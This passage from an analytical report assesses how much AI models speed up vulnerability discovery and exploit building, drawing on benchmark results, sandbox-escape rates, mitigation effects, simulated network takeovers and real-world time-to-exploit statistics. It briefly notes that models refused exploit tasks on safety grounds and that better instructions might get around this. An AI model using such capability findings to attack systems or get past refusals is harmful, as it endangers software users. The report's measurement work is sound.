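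The 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's total for the same date is 629, and Garrity separately traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism partly justified and partly based on a misreading. The totals also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. But even if the total is 629, most reported flaws had no fix.

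Garrity also questions how 94.2 percent of reviewed findings can be valid when so many are duplicates or withdrawn. The figure is that high partly because Anthropic counts any real bug as valid, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. Many of the valid findings may therefore be already known or unimportant.

Duplicates make up 22.5 percent of the ledger, about the same as the highest rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues found before AI, which was for Android. But the ledger's share is not a reliable measure of rediscovery, because copies of Anthropic's own model may have found some flaws twice. The number of duplicates also jumped from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which suggests that Anthropic relabelled many entries at once.

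In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets open-source projects request scans and moves the work of checking the results to their maintainers. The curl project received 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By early November, the curl team had assessed 25 of the first 34. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. That is a confirmation rate of 24 percent, compared with 94 percent at the security firms. The firms had mainly checked whether a bug was real, while the curl team checked whether it was a security problem. curl had also been searched for vulnerabilities more thoroughly than most programs.

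Even correct reports take time to handle. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. For each report, someone has to verify it, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and write a public explanation. Companies with large security teams can do this faster. Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox flaws in one release, after averaging 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, and Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

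Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In April it had promised to publish details within 135 days of reporting a flaw. Unless maintainers fix flaws faster, the shorter period will make more of them public before they are fixed.

The backlog hardly slows attackers. They need only one exploitable flaw, can stop checking once they have it, and don't have to wait for a maintainer. An attacker with a similar model might also find any of the unfixed flaws in the queue.

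### Which parts of a search AI shortens

No published study has timed people and AI models searching the same current software for the same kind of flaw. The closest comparison is an estimate by the security company Palo Alto Networks that AI models did a year's worth of penetration testing (attacks an organization commissions on its own systems) in under three weeks. That is a speed-up of at least 17 times, but the company was estimating its own work, and Epoch AI, which quotes the estimate, doesn't break down the hours.

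A rough check gives a similar range. GPT-5.6-Sol broke a rule in seven of 13 Android apps, taking at most four hours per app. Ablon and Bogart's human teams typically spent a week to a month on a product, or about 40 to 170 working hours. This suggests a speed-up of at least 10 to 40 times for the apps where the model succeeded. But the human teams were mostly looking for more valuable flaws in harder targets, so the speed-up for their kind of search could be much lower.

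AI saves time mostly in reading code, guessing where it might fail and building an input that triggers the failure. For memory errors, automatic checking also removes most false alarms within minutes. AI may also shorten preparation, since a paragraph of instructions can replace some of the weeks that Google Project Zero spent on tools and background reading. Nobody has measured that saving.

Deciding whether a real bug matters still takes people hours, and getting it fixed can take months. Finding flaws 20 times faster therefore mostly adds to a defender's backlog of unfixed flaws, unless reviewing and fixing speed up too. An attacker looking for a single flaw benefits much more, although the flaw still has to be good enough to build an exploit on.

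## Measuring how much AI speeds up building exploits

An attacker who has found a flaw, by searching for one or by studying a vendor's fix, still has to build an exploit for it. Headlines about AI building exploits often conflate three results: crashing the software, gaining partial control of it, and completing an exploit that works with security mitigations on. Some models that crash most of their targets have never completed an exploit.

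### A crash, partial control and a full exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured these steps separately. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, a model received the source code, the patch and a short description. It had three attempts of up to 300 turns each, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one action. V8 ran with its usual mitigations, including an inner sandbox that confines damage to V8's own memory. A program checked the results and gave a model credit only for what worked three times, with memory arranged differently each time.

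The table shows how many of the 41 flaws six of the models took to each stage in at least one attempt.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside the sandbox | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
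| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 triggered two thirds of the flaws without completing an exploit, so counting crashes as exploits would have given it a score of 27. More turns probably wouldn't have helped the weaker models much, because many of their attempts stalled long before the limit. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit, for $17.80, when it ran in OpenAI's own software for coding agents. The benchmark's leaderboard lists two exploits for it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

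Later stages also took longer. In the runs that reached each stage, Mythos Preview needed an average of 38 minutes to trigger the flaw, 76 minutes to gain some control inside the sandbox and just over two hours to gain some control outside it. Only 41 of its 123 runs got outside the sandbox.

Mythos Preview's result often appears as 21 of 41 flaws instead of 18. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the higher number combines two versions of the test. In the second version, the test software sent the model reminders, for example to keep going if it stopped early. These reminders were automatic, although The Decoder describes them as human hints. With reminders, Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws, including three it had failed to exploit without them, but missed five it had exploited before. The 21 counts each flaw it exploited in at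 least one of six attempts across the two versions.

Even a full exploit in this test gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab. The attacker usually needs at least one more flaw to escape the barrier around the tab and take over the computer.

The flaws had been public for some time, so the models may have seen write-ups of them in training. Lee and Brumley can't rule that out, but at least one exploit is hard to explain as copying. Mythos Preview built a highly reliable exploit for a flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

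### The N-day study in detail

Xiao and colleagues used newer flaws than Lee and Brumley did. They tested models on 18 Firefox patches from February and March 2026 and 21 Windows patches from January and February. All of them came out after the training data of every tested model ended. Each model had three attempts at each patch, without internet access. The results in the table are for Mythos Preview.

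| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| What the model received | The change to the source code, the component's name, a severity rating, and test builds from before and after the fix | The compiled files from before and after the fix, function names, a reconstruction of the code, a list of changed functions, and Microsoft's advisory |
| Proofs of concept | 14, in about three hours | 18, within six hours |
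| Full exploits | 8, in about 12 hours | 8 |
| AI charges for proofs of concept | Not stated | About $2,200 |
| AI charges for exploits | Not stated | $15,700 |

The times are for working on all the patches in parallel, so 12 hours is how long the slowest of the eight Firefox exploits took, not the sum. The Windows times leave out about two hours of automatic processing that produced the reconstructed code and the list of changes.

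For Firefox, a proof of concept had to crash the unpatched version and leave the patched one running. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that web code can't normally reach, and it had to fail on the patched version. It didn't have to escape the browser's outer sandbox, because the test used only the engine. For Windows, an exploit had to get past the kernel's mitigations and give an ordinary user full control of the machine, on a fresh copy that the model had never touched. An AI grader then reran the exploit and looked for signs of cheating.

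Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's public models, came close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but fell far behind at building exploits. It produced proofs of concept for 11 of the Firefox patches and 15 of the Windows ones. It turned only two of the Firefox crashes and none of the Windows ones into exploits, although in several attempts it got most of the parts it needed. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one Firefox exploit.

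Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times per patch, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Xiao and colleagues don't report a similar test for full exploits.

They also don't say whether the $15,700 includes failed runs. Three attempts at each of 21 patches make 63 runs. If it covers all 63, each run cost about $250 and each of the eight exploits about $2,000. If it covers only eight successful runs, and the other 55 cost as much each, the total was nearly $124,000, or about $15,000 per exploit.

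The lower figure seems more likely, because Mythos Preview's 123 runs in ExploitBench cost an average of $204, including failed runs. Together they cost about $25,000 and exploited 18 flaws, or roughly $1,400 per flaw.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed the kernel with 13 of them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's ratings may need to change. The crashes alone don't show that, because the ratings are about exploitation, not crashes. The full exploit the model built for a flaw in the "unlikely" group is better evidence, but it is only one case.

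### How much depends on the mitigations

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has far more tasks, based on 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Its main results are for software with the mitigations switched off. For each flaw, a model was given a description and an input that already triggered the flaw, but not the patch. It had one attempt of up to two hours. To succeed, it had to run code it had no permission to run and use that to capture a secret. An AI judge also had to agree that the exploit used the assigned flaw.

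Wang and colleagues then reran each model's successes with standard mitigations on.

| Model | Solved with mitigations off | Still solved with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mitigations stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits, more than 80 percent of GPT-5.5's, and all 38 from the four weakest models combined. The success figures with mitigations on are probably slightly too low, because a model that failed a task the first time didn't get another chance at it.

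The loss also depended on the target. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits but only 25 of its 107 exploits for ordinary programs. So many of the V8 exploits may have survived because the models escaped V8's inner sandbox with techniques others had already published. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 solved 22 tasks with mitigations off and eight with them on, while Mythos Preview solved 12 and three.

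An attacker with access to both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could do more than either model's score suggests. Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions.

ExploitGym also shows that counting only successful runs understates the cost of a success. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost an average of $23 each, but all 898 runs cost about $31,000, or about $260 per success, even with the mitigations off.

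### Newer models

Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure exploit building. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were about equal, partly because they looked at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

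A test on Firefox 147 compares more models. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built one 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. The test starts from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, with five attempts at each group, or 250 in all. As in the N-day study, the target is the JavaScript engine without the browser's outer sandbox.

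| Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview | 181 |
| Opus 5 | 131 |
| Mythos 5 | 221 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card*, and the figures for the three newest models come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026).

These figures count successful attempts, many of which exploited the same flaw. A model could start from one crash and switch to another that looked more promising. The Mythos Preview system card reports that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and that the model exploited only four distinct flaws. The 181 successes therefore measure how reliably Mythos Preview could pick out and exploit a few good flaws. They don't mean that it could exploit 72 percent of the flaws in Firefox. The test can also measure little further progress, because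 Mythos 5.1 succeeds 98 percent of the time.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 completed a full exploit in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, or 54 percent, so the benchmark still leaves some room for improvement. Only 41 of Mythos Preview's 123 runs without reminders got outside the sandbox, so at most a third of them can have completed a full exploit. ExploitBench grades 16 abilities separately, and the average score out of 16 rose from 9.55 for Mythos Preview to 11.80 for Mythos 5.1 without reminders, and from 9.90 to 12.61 with them. Mythos 5.1 also did better than Mythos 5 on a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks, although each model judged whether its own exploits had used the right flaw.

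Other companies' models have been catching up. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, OpenAI reported ExploitBench scores of 73.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 78 percent for Mythos 5. These scores probably measure the share of graded abilities that a model showed in at least one of three attempts, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. Mythos Preview scored 74 percent on this measure but fully exploited about half of the flaws.

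In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to 12 months. By September at the latest, a broadly available model had almost the same score on this benchmark. (An ordinary user may get much less out of such a model if its safety filters block exploit work, as they did in tests of GPT-5.5.)

### Test conditions that change the result

Most of these tests make exploit building easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others.

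| Condition | Where it applies | Effect on AI's apparent ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model starts with the patch | N-day study, ExploitBench | Fair for N-days, too high for zero-days |
| The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw | ExploitGym, Firefox 147 | Too high, unless the attacker would have one |
| The target is an engine without the rest of the browser | All the browser tests | Too high |
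| Mitigations are off | ExploitGym's main results | Too high |
| The best or fastest of several attempts counts | N-day study, ExploitBench | Too high for a single attempt |
| Exploits that use a different flaw don't count | ExploitGym, N-day study | Too low for an attacker who just wants access |
| Time, tokens or turns are limited | All | Too low for a well-funded attacker |
| Some tasks may be impossible | ExploitGym, possibly the N-day study | Too low |

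Counting the fastest of three attempts can be fair when speed is what matters, because an attacker can run three copies at once and stop when one succeeds. But the attacker has to pay for all three copies, so a fair report would give either the fastest time with the cost of three runs or the typical time with the cost of one.

Rejecting exploits that use a flaw other than the assigned one lowers the scores in ExploitGym considerably. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks, but the judge found that 69 of those exploits relied on another flaw, leaving 157. GPT-5.5 captured it in 210 tasks, and 90 of those exploits relied on another flaw, leaving 120. Often the model had noticed a better flaw nearby while studying the one it had been given. For Mythos Preview, the 157 is the better guide to how dangerous a particular flaw is, and the 226 is the better guide to whether the model can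 break into a program. However, old software often has several known flaws, so the 226 may overstate how often this would work on an up-to-date program.

Impossible tasks also lower a model's score. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 percent of the flaws could lead to a full exploit with mitigations off. If 65 percent is right, about 584 tasks are solvable, and Mythos Preview's success rate rises from 17 percent of all tasks to 27 percent of the solvable ones. Nobody has made a similar estimate for the tests with mitigations on. ExploitBench has less of this problem, because people had already exploited its flaws or strongly suspected they could be exploited.

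The two-hour limit in ExploitGym cut off 36 percent of GPT-5.5's attempts and 24 percent of Mythos Preview's. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with around 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still completing more exploits well after two hours, so its score depends heavily on the time limit.

Some low scores have little to do with skill. Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, often because it decided too early that a flaw couldn't be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Wang and colleagues used only one set of instructions, and an attacker might get around either problem with better ones.

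### Why there is no median to compare with 22 days

The N-day study's results can't be compared directly with BUSBY's median development time of 22 days, because Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the patches in each half of the study, so neither half has a median. On Windows it exploited eight of 21, and a median would have required 11. The other 13 cases are censored, so it is unknown how much longer their exploits would have taken or whether they were possible.

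The Firefox set came closer to having a median, and one more exploit, the ninth, would have given it one. That median would have been the time of the slowest success, which was more than 12 hours. A result this sensitive to one extra exploit isn't a sound basis for estimating a speed-up.

Using the median of the successes instead would make the model look too fast. More than half of its targets ended without an exploit, compared with about 14 percent of BUSBY's entries, so the model's successes are mostly the easier cases, while BUSBY's include many of the harder ones.

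Comparing how long each took to finish the same share of its targets avoids this problem. Mythos Preview finished 44 percent of the Firefox set in about 12 hours. BUSBY's published times suggest that it took about 23 days to finish 44 percent of its entries, including those that stopped at a proof of concept. But the tasks still differed, notably in that BUSBY had no patch to start from. A proper comparison would give experienced people the same 21 patches, the same files and a fixed number of hours, and count their failures too.

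### What this shows about N-days

The evidence that AI can quickly build exploits for N-days is strong. Lee and Brumley, Wang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues tested different software and checked the results in different ways, but all found that Mythos Preview could build full exploits for a substantial share of known flaws within hours. Anthropic helped with or ran all three tests of Mythos Preview, but Lee and Brumley verified the ExploitBench transcripts themselves.

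The ability to build exploits is also recent. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely build them, even in simulations with most defences off. The ExploitGym results are consistent with this: Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks with mitigations off and none with them on.

A success rate below half is still a serious problem for defenders, because an attacker can often choose which patch to work on. Suppose an attacker picks five of the 21 Windows patches at random. The chance that Mythos Preview could exploit none of them is

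$$\frac{\binom{13}{5}}{\binom{21}{5}} = \frac{1287}{20349} \approx 0.06$$

so the attacker would get at least one exploit about 94 percent of the time. (This assumes the same success rate as in the study, with three attempts per patch.) An attacker who needs one particular flaw to work has only a 38 percent chance.

All the Windows exploits require the attacker to already have an ordinary user's access to the machine. None of these studies measured the extra time it would take to get that access or to make an exploit work on computers that differ from the test machine.

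### What this shows about zero-days

The evidence for zero-days is weaker, mainly because most of it consists of successes with no count of failures. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser, and in one case combined four flaws to break out of a browser completely. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. These examples show that AI can sometimes do the whole job, but not how often it succeeds. Anthropic also had to withhold most of the details because vendors hadn't yet fixed the flaws.

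Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives some idea of how often the model fails. The model receives an entry point into an up-to-date open-source program, with no hint about any flaw, and has to find one and use it to gain as much control as it can. The test covers roughly 830 entry points that had crashed before.

| Model | Caused at least a crash | Took control of what the program does next |
|---|---|---|
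| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

All three models caused crashes about equally often, so nearly all the improvement was in exploit building. But even Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade, which is one step short of a full exploit, on only about 2 percent of the entry points. The rate may be low because many of these flaws allow nothing more than a crash. One of the researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought that only 0.5 to 1 percent of crashes were usefully exploitable.

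AI does better where a flaw is easy to exploit once someone has found it. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The models had to find the flaw themselves, and Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, stealing $35 million in simulation. But thieves had already robbed all of these contracts, so each was certain to contain an exploitable flaw. The contracts are also much smaller than a browser, and mitigations against memory errors don't protect them.

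The Android apps that Zhang and colleagues tested are similar in that most of the work of exploiting them is noticing what an app wrongly allows. Every success in the test was a working attack, not just a bug report, and the models produced many of these attacks from the compiled app alone. Also giving them the source code raised the success rate only from 28.8 to 32.8 percent.

A model working alone can still fail against well-defended targets. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Outside testers also had an early version of the model try to escape a properly configured, fully patched sandbox, and it found no new way out.

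AI has done more when working with an expert. XBOW's Chrome exploit chain took six days to build, after months of preparation, and worked against the browser's full defences. Nobody has published how many similar projects failed, so the success rate for zero-day chains and the typical time to build one are unknown.

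## Checking the results against real attacks

A laboratory test ends when the exploit works, but an attacker still has to use the exploit against someone, and building it faster doesn't shorten that step. If AI is helping attackers, the effect should eventually appear in records of real break-ins, but those records also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Between a working exploit and a successful attack

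Some flaws are much harder than others to exploit outside the laboratory, as two cases from 2023 show. According to Help Net Security, attackers exploited a flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, soon after an exploit became available. They took much longer to exploit a memory-corruption flaw in Fortinet's firewall software, although exploits for it appeared immediately. Mandiant's analysts explained that the WooCommerce flaw was simple enough to attack automatically, while the Fortinet systems had several mitigations that made exploitation slower and less reliable.

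The attacker also has to choose targets and reach them. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* found evidence of attacks on 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019. Only 6 percent of the 473 affected more than one in 100 organisations. Among flaws from 2023 with a public proof of concept or exploit, 72 percent had no known attacks. Some of those had only a proof of concept. For the others, attackers had an exploit but either didn't use it or used it without being noticed.

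Many attackers need to stay hidden after breaking in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in Mandiant's investigations of break-ins during 2025, the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. A spy who needs months of access gains little from an exploit built in hours if it sets off an alarm on the first day.

Once inside, the attacker has to find the right systems and do something there, such as copying data or demanding a ransom. Mandiant (2024) reports that its red teams, experts whom customers hire to attack their own systems, take five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives, which is a useful human baseline for this stage.

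Criminals have sped up some of this work for reasons other than AI, so a speed-up alone doesn't show that AI was responsible. The median time for a group that had broken into a network to hand its access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the group breaking in now often installs the second group's tools straight away.

Attacks can also begin without an exploit. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 32 percent of intrusions began with an exploit. Others began with deceptive phone calls (11 percent), access left over from an earlier break-in (10 percent) or deceptive emails (6 percent). Faster exploit development helps attackers who use these other methods only if they switch to exploits.

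### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish. An attack on its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so AISI expects it to do better with a larger budget.

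A later version finished six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But the later version also completed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment and had defeated the earlier one. That makes a real improvement more likely. (The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.)

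The simulations leave out much of what makes real attacks hard. No one defends the networks, they lack common security tools, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access, but can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The 20 hours is also an estimate for the simulation, and real networks probably take longer. Mandiant's red teams need five to seven days to reach their objectives, or 40 to 56 hours at eight hours a day. Those objectives vary and may not include taking over a whole network. A good next test would add defenders who can remove the model from the network, and would record how often they detect it. AISI plans to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time response.

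### What starts and stops each clock

Several organisations measure time-to-exploit in real attacks, and their latest figures range from −7 to 80 days. Mandiant publishes an average in its yearly M-Trends report. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) uses the company's own catalogue of exploited flaws. The website Zero Day Clock combines public catalogues and explains how in its *Methodology*. Cogent's *The Detection Gap* (2026) covers 69,159 flaws published between January 2025 and April 2026. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses CISA's catalogue.

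| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | The vendor releases a fix | First known attack | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracks (138 for 2023) | Mean 63 days in 2018–19, −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | The flaw's public record appears | Earliest evidence of an attack | Flaws of any age with first evidence of attacks in the period | Median 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
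| Zero Day Clock | The flaw appears in the US National Vulnerability Database | Earliest date in the catalogues it uses | 3,515 exploited flaws, grouped by the year in their official number | Median 771 days for 2018, 0 for 2025 |
| Cogent | The flaw's public record appears | A working exploit appears, whether or not anyone attacks | Published flaws with an exploit | Mean 125.3 days in January 2025, 0.5 in April 2026 |
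| Rapid7 | The flaw's public record appears | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Median 8.5 days in 2024, 5 in 2025 |

Cogent's measurement can end without an attack, so its half-day average doesn't measure how soon victims are in danger. It may also end at code that doesn't work. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that fake AI-written proofs of concept are now common for well-known flaws. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 of the flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, about a fifth of the total, and found that AI-generated code, some of it useless, accounted for much of the growth. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found a public proof of concept for only 2.6 percent of flaws from January 2024 to September 2025. These two counts of what is publicly available differ eightfold, so the date when the first exploit appeared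 must be uncertain too.

The disagreement between VulnCheck and Zero Day Clock is more surprising, because they rely on much of the same data. VulnCheck found that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29 percent in 2025 to 23 percent in the first half of 2026. Zero Day Clock shows the share rising from 54 to 68 percent.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the two sources group the flaws. VulnCheck's figure for 2025 covers 884 flaws first known to be under attack that year, including some public since before 2021. Attackers had exploited about 256 of them by the day each was published. Zero Day Clock's figure for 2025 covers only the 483 flaws it lists with 2025 numbers. Nearly all of the 256 probably have 2025 numbers, because they were new when the attacks began, and 256 is 53 percent of 483. The two sources therefore roughly agree on how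 many flaws attackers exploited by publication day, but they divide that number by different totals.

### Why recent delays look shorter

Zero Day Clock's grouping makes recent years look faster even if attackers haven't changed. Its statistics date from May 2026, when a flaw published that January could have a delay of at most four months, while one from 2018 could have a delay of eight years. Any later attacks on the recent flaws are missing from the statistics, and those are all slow cases.

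Suppose attackers eventually exploit 100 of the flaws published each year, on the same schedule every year. They exploit 25 by the day of publication, 15 more within a month, 30 more within a year and the other 30 later. The result depends on how long an observer has waited.

| Time since publication | Exploited flaws seen so far | Median delay | Exploited by publication day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 40 | 0 days or less | 63% |
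| One year | 70 | Less than a month | 36% |
| Ten years | 100 | Between a month and a year | 25% |

The median falls from months to zero even though the attackers' behavior doesn't change. Zero Day Clock's own shares, 19 percent for 2018 and 68 percent for 2026, cover a similar range. Its 2026 figure is based on only 44 flaws. But the cut-off probably doesn't explain everything. Flaws numbered 2024 had mostly been public for at least 16 months, and Zero Day Clock still counts 48 percent of them as exploited by publication day.

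Cogent's series has the same problem if it groups flaws by month of publication, as seems likely. Cogent released its results in late May 2026, so the delay could be at most eight weeks for a flaw published that April, but 16 months for one published in January 2025. This difference guaranteed that the average would fall, though not that it would fall all the way from 125 days to half a day. Cogent credits AI-assisted exploit development for the fall. To support that, it would need to count only exploits that appeared within, for example, 30 days of publication, and leave out any month too recent for all its flaws to have had the full 30 days.

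Older flaws also appear to have been exploited more slowly than they were. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that almost nobody kept systematic records of exploited flaws in 2018, so the recorded date of exploitation can be years after the first attack, as with CISA's catalogue. Zero Day Clock tries to correct for this by using the date when exploit code appeared for some older flaws, but that date is only a rough substitute for the date of an attack.

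Jericho's other main objection is that Zero Day Clock starts counting too late, because a flaw's public record often appears after people have already discussed the flaw elsewhere. Tenable found that flaws take an average of 15 days to reach the database whose dates Zero Day Clock uses. With that delay, an attack ten days after disclosure would count as a zero-day. For 2024, Zero Day Clock showed 320 zero-days, while VulnDB, a commercial database that tracks disclosure dates separately, showed 89. Jericho works on VulnDB and so has an interest in the comparison, but the objection about dates is easy to check and probably right.

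By September 2026, Zero Day Clock had redesigned its main page. It now shows the number of published flaws beside the number listed as exploited. The page states that exploited flaws are counted by the date they were listed, not the date of the first attack.

Early attacks have also become easier to notice. In November 2026, VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a program for medical records, and put decoy OpenEMR systems on the internet. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived within 24 hours. CISA's catalogue still listed none of these flaws in early December. Without the decoys, the flaws might have entered the statistics months later or not at all.

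### How zero-days pull down an average

Because zero-days count as negative times, Mandiant's average can fall when only their share of the sample changes. Suppose attackers always begin using zero-days 20 days before the fix and N-days 40 days after it. If 58 percent of the flaws are zero-days, the mean is

$$0.58 \times (-20) + 0.42 \times 40 \approx 5 \text{ days}$$

and if 70 percent are, it is

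$$0.70 \times (-20) + 0.30 \times 40 = -2 \text{ days}$$

No attacker has become faster. Zero-days made up 58 percent of Mandiant's sample for 2018–19 and 70 percent of its sample for 2023.

Very late attacks distort the average in the other direction. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 flaws, mentions some that attackers first exploited in 2019, many years after the fix. In a sample of 60, one delay of nine years raises the mean by about 55 days. Mandiant's average for that period was 63 days, so that figure depends heavily on whether such cases were included.

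Counting N-days separately from zero-days avoids both problems. Attackers first exploited about 25 of Metrick and colleagues' 60 flaws after the fix was public, roughly 16 within a month and nine later. They exploited two of the flaws within hours. For nine flaws, the first likely attacks came within two days of someone publishing a proof of concept or exploit. All this happened by 2019, before language models could help, so an attack within a day or two of disclosure isn't evidence that AI was involved.

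### What changed in the first half of 2026

VulnCheck published the full distribution of delays, which is more informative than the median. The percentages in the table are shares of each period's total.

| Delay from publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or attack came first | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
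| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

The fall in the median from 120 days to 80 isn't good evidence that attackers got faster. It happened mainly because fewer very old flaws entered the catalogue. Among flaws no more than two years old, the median rose slightly between the two periods, from less than a month to a little over one.

AI help with N-days should appear first in the second row, which counts flaws exploited between one and 31 days after publication. Attackers exploited 75 such flaws in half a year, compared with 80 in all of 2025, so the rate nearly doubled. But the number of published flaws was also about 50 percent higher than in an average half of 2025. Relative to the number of published flaws, the increase was about 28 percent, which could be chance with so few cases.

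VulnCheck adds the first two rows together and concludes that early exploitation held steady, at about 200 flaws in the half-year. The total barely changed partly because a fall in attacks on or before publication day offset a rise in attacks soon afterwards. The fall and the rise could have separate causes, and AI-built N-day exploits would affect only the rise.

The mix of software also affects these figures. A third of the newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, which run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Several companies have been reporting many more such flaws since 2024. Many plugin flaws are much easier to exploit than browser or operating system flaws, so a rise in this group would be weak evidence about the ability that the laboratory tests measure.

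### Zero-days and the share of flaws that attackers use

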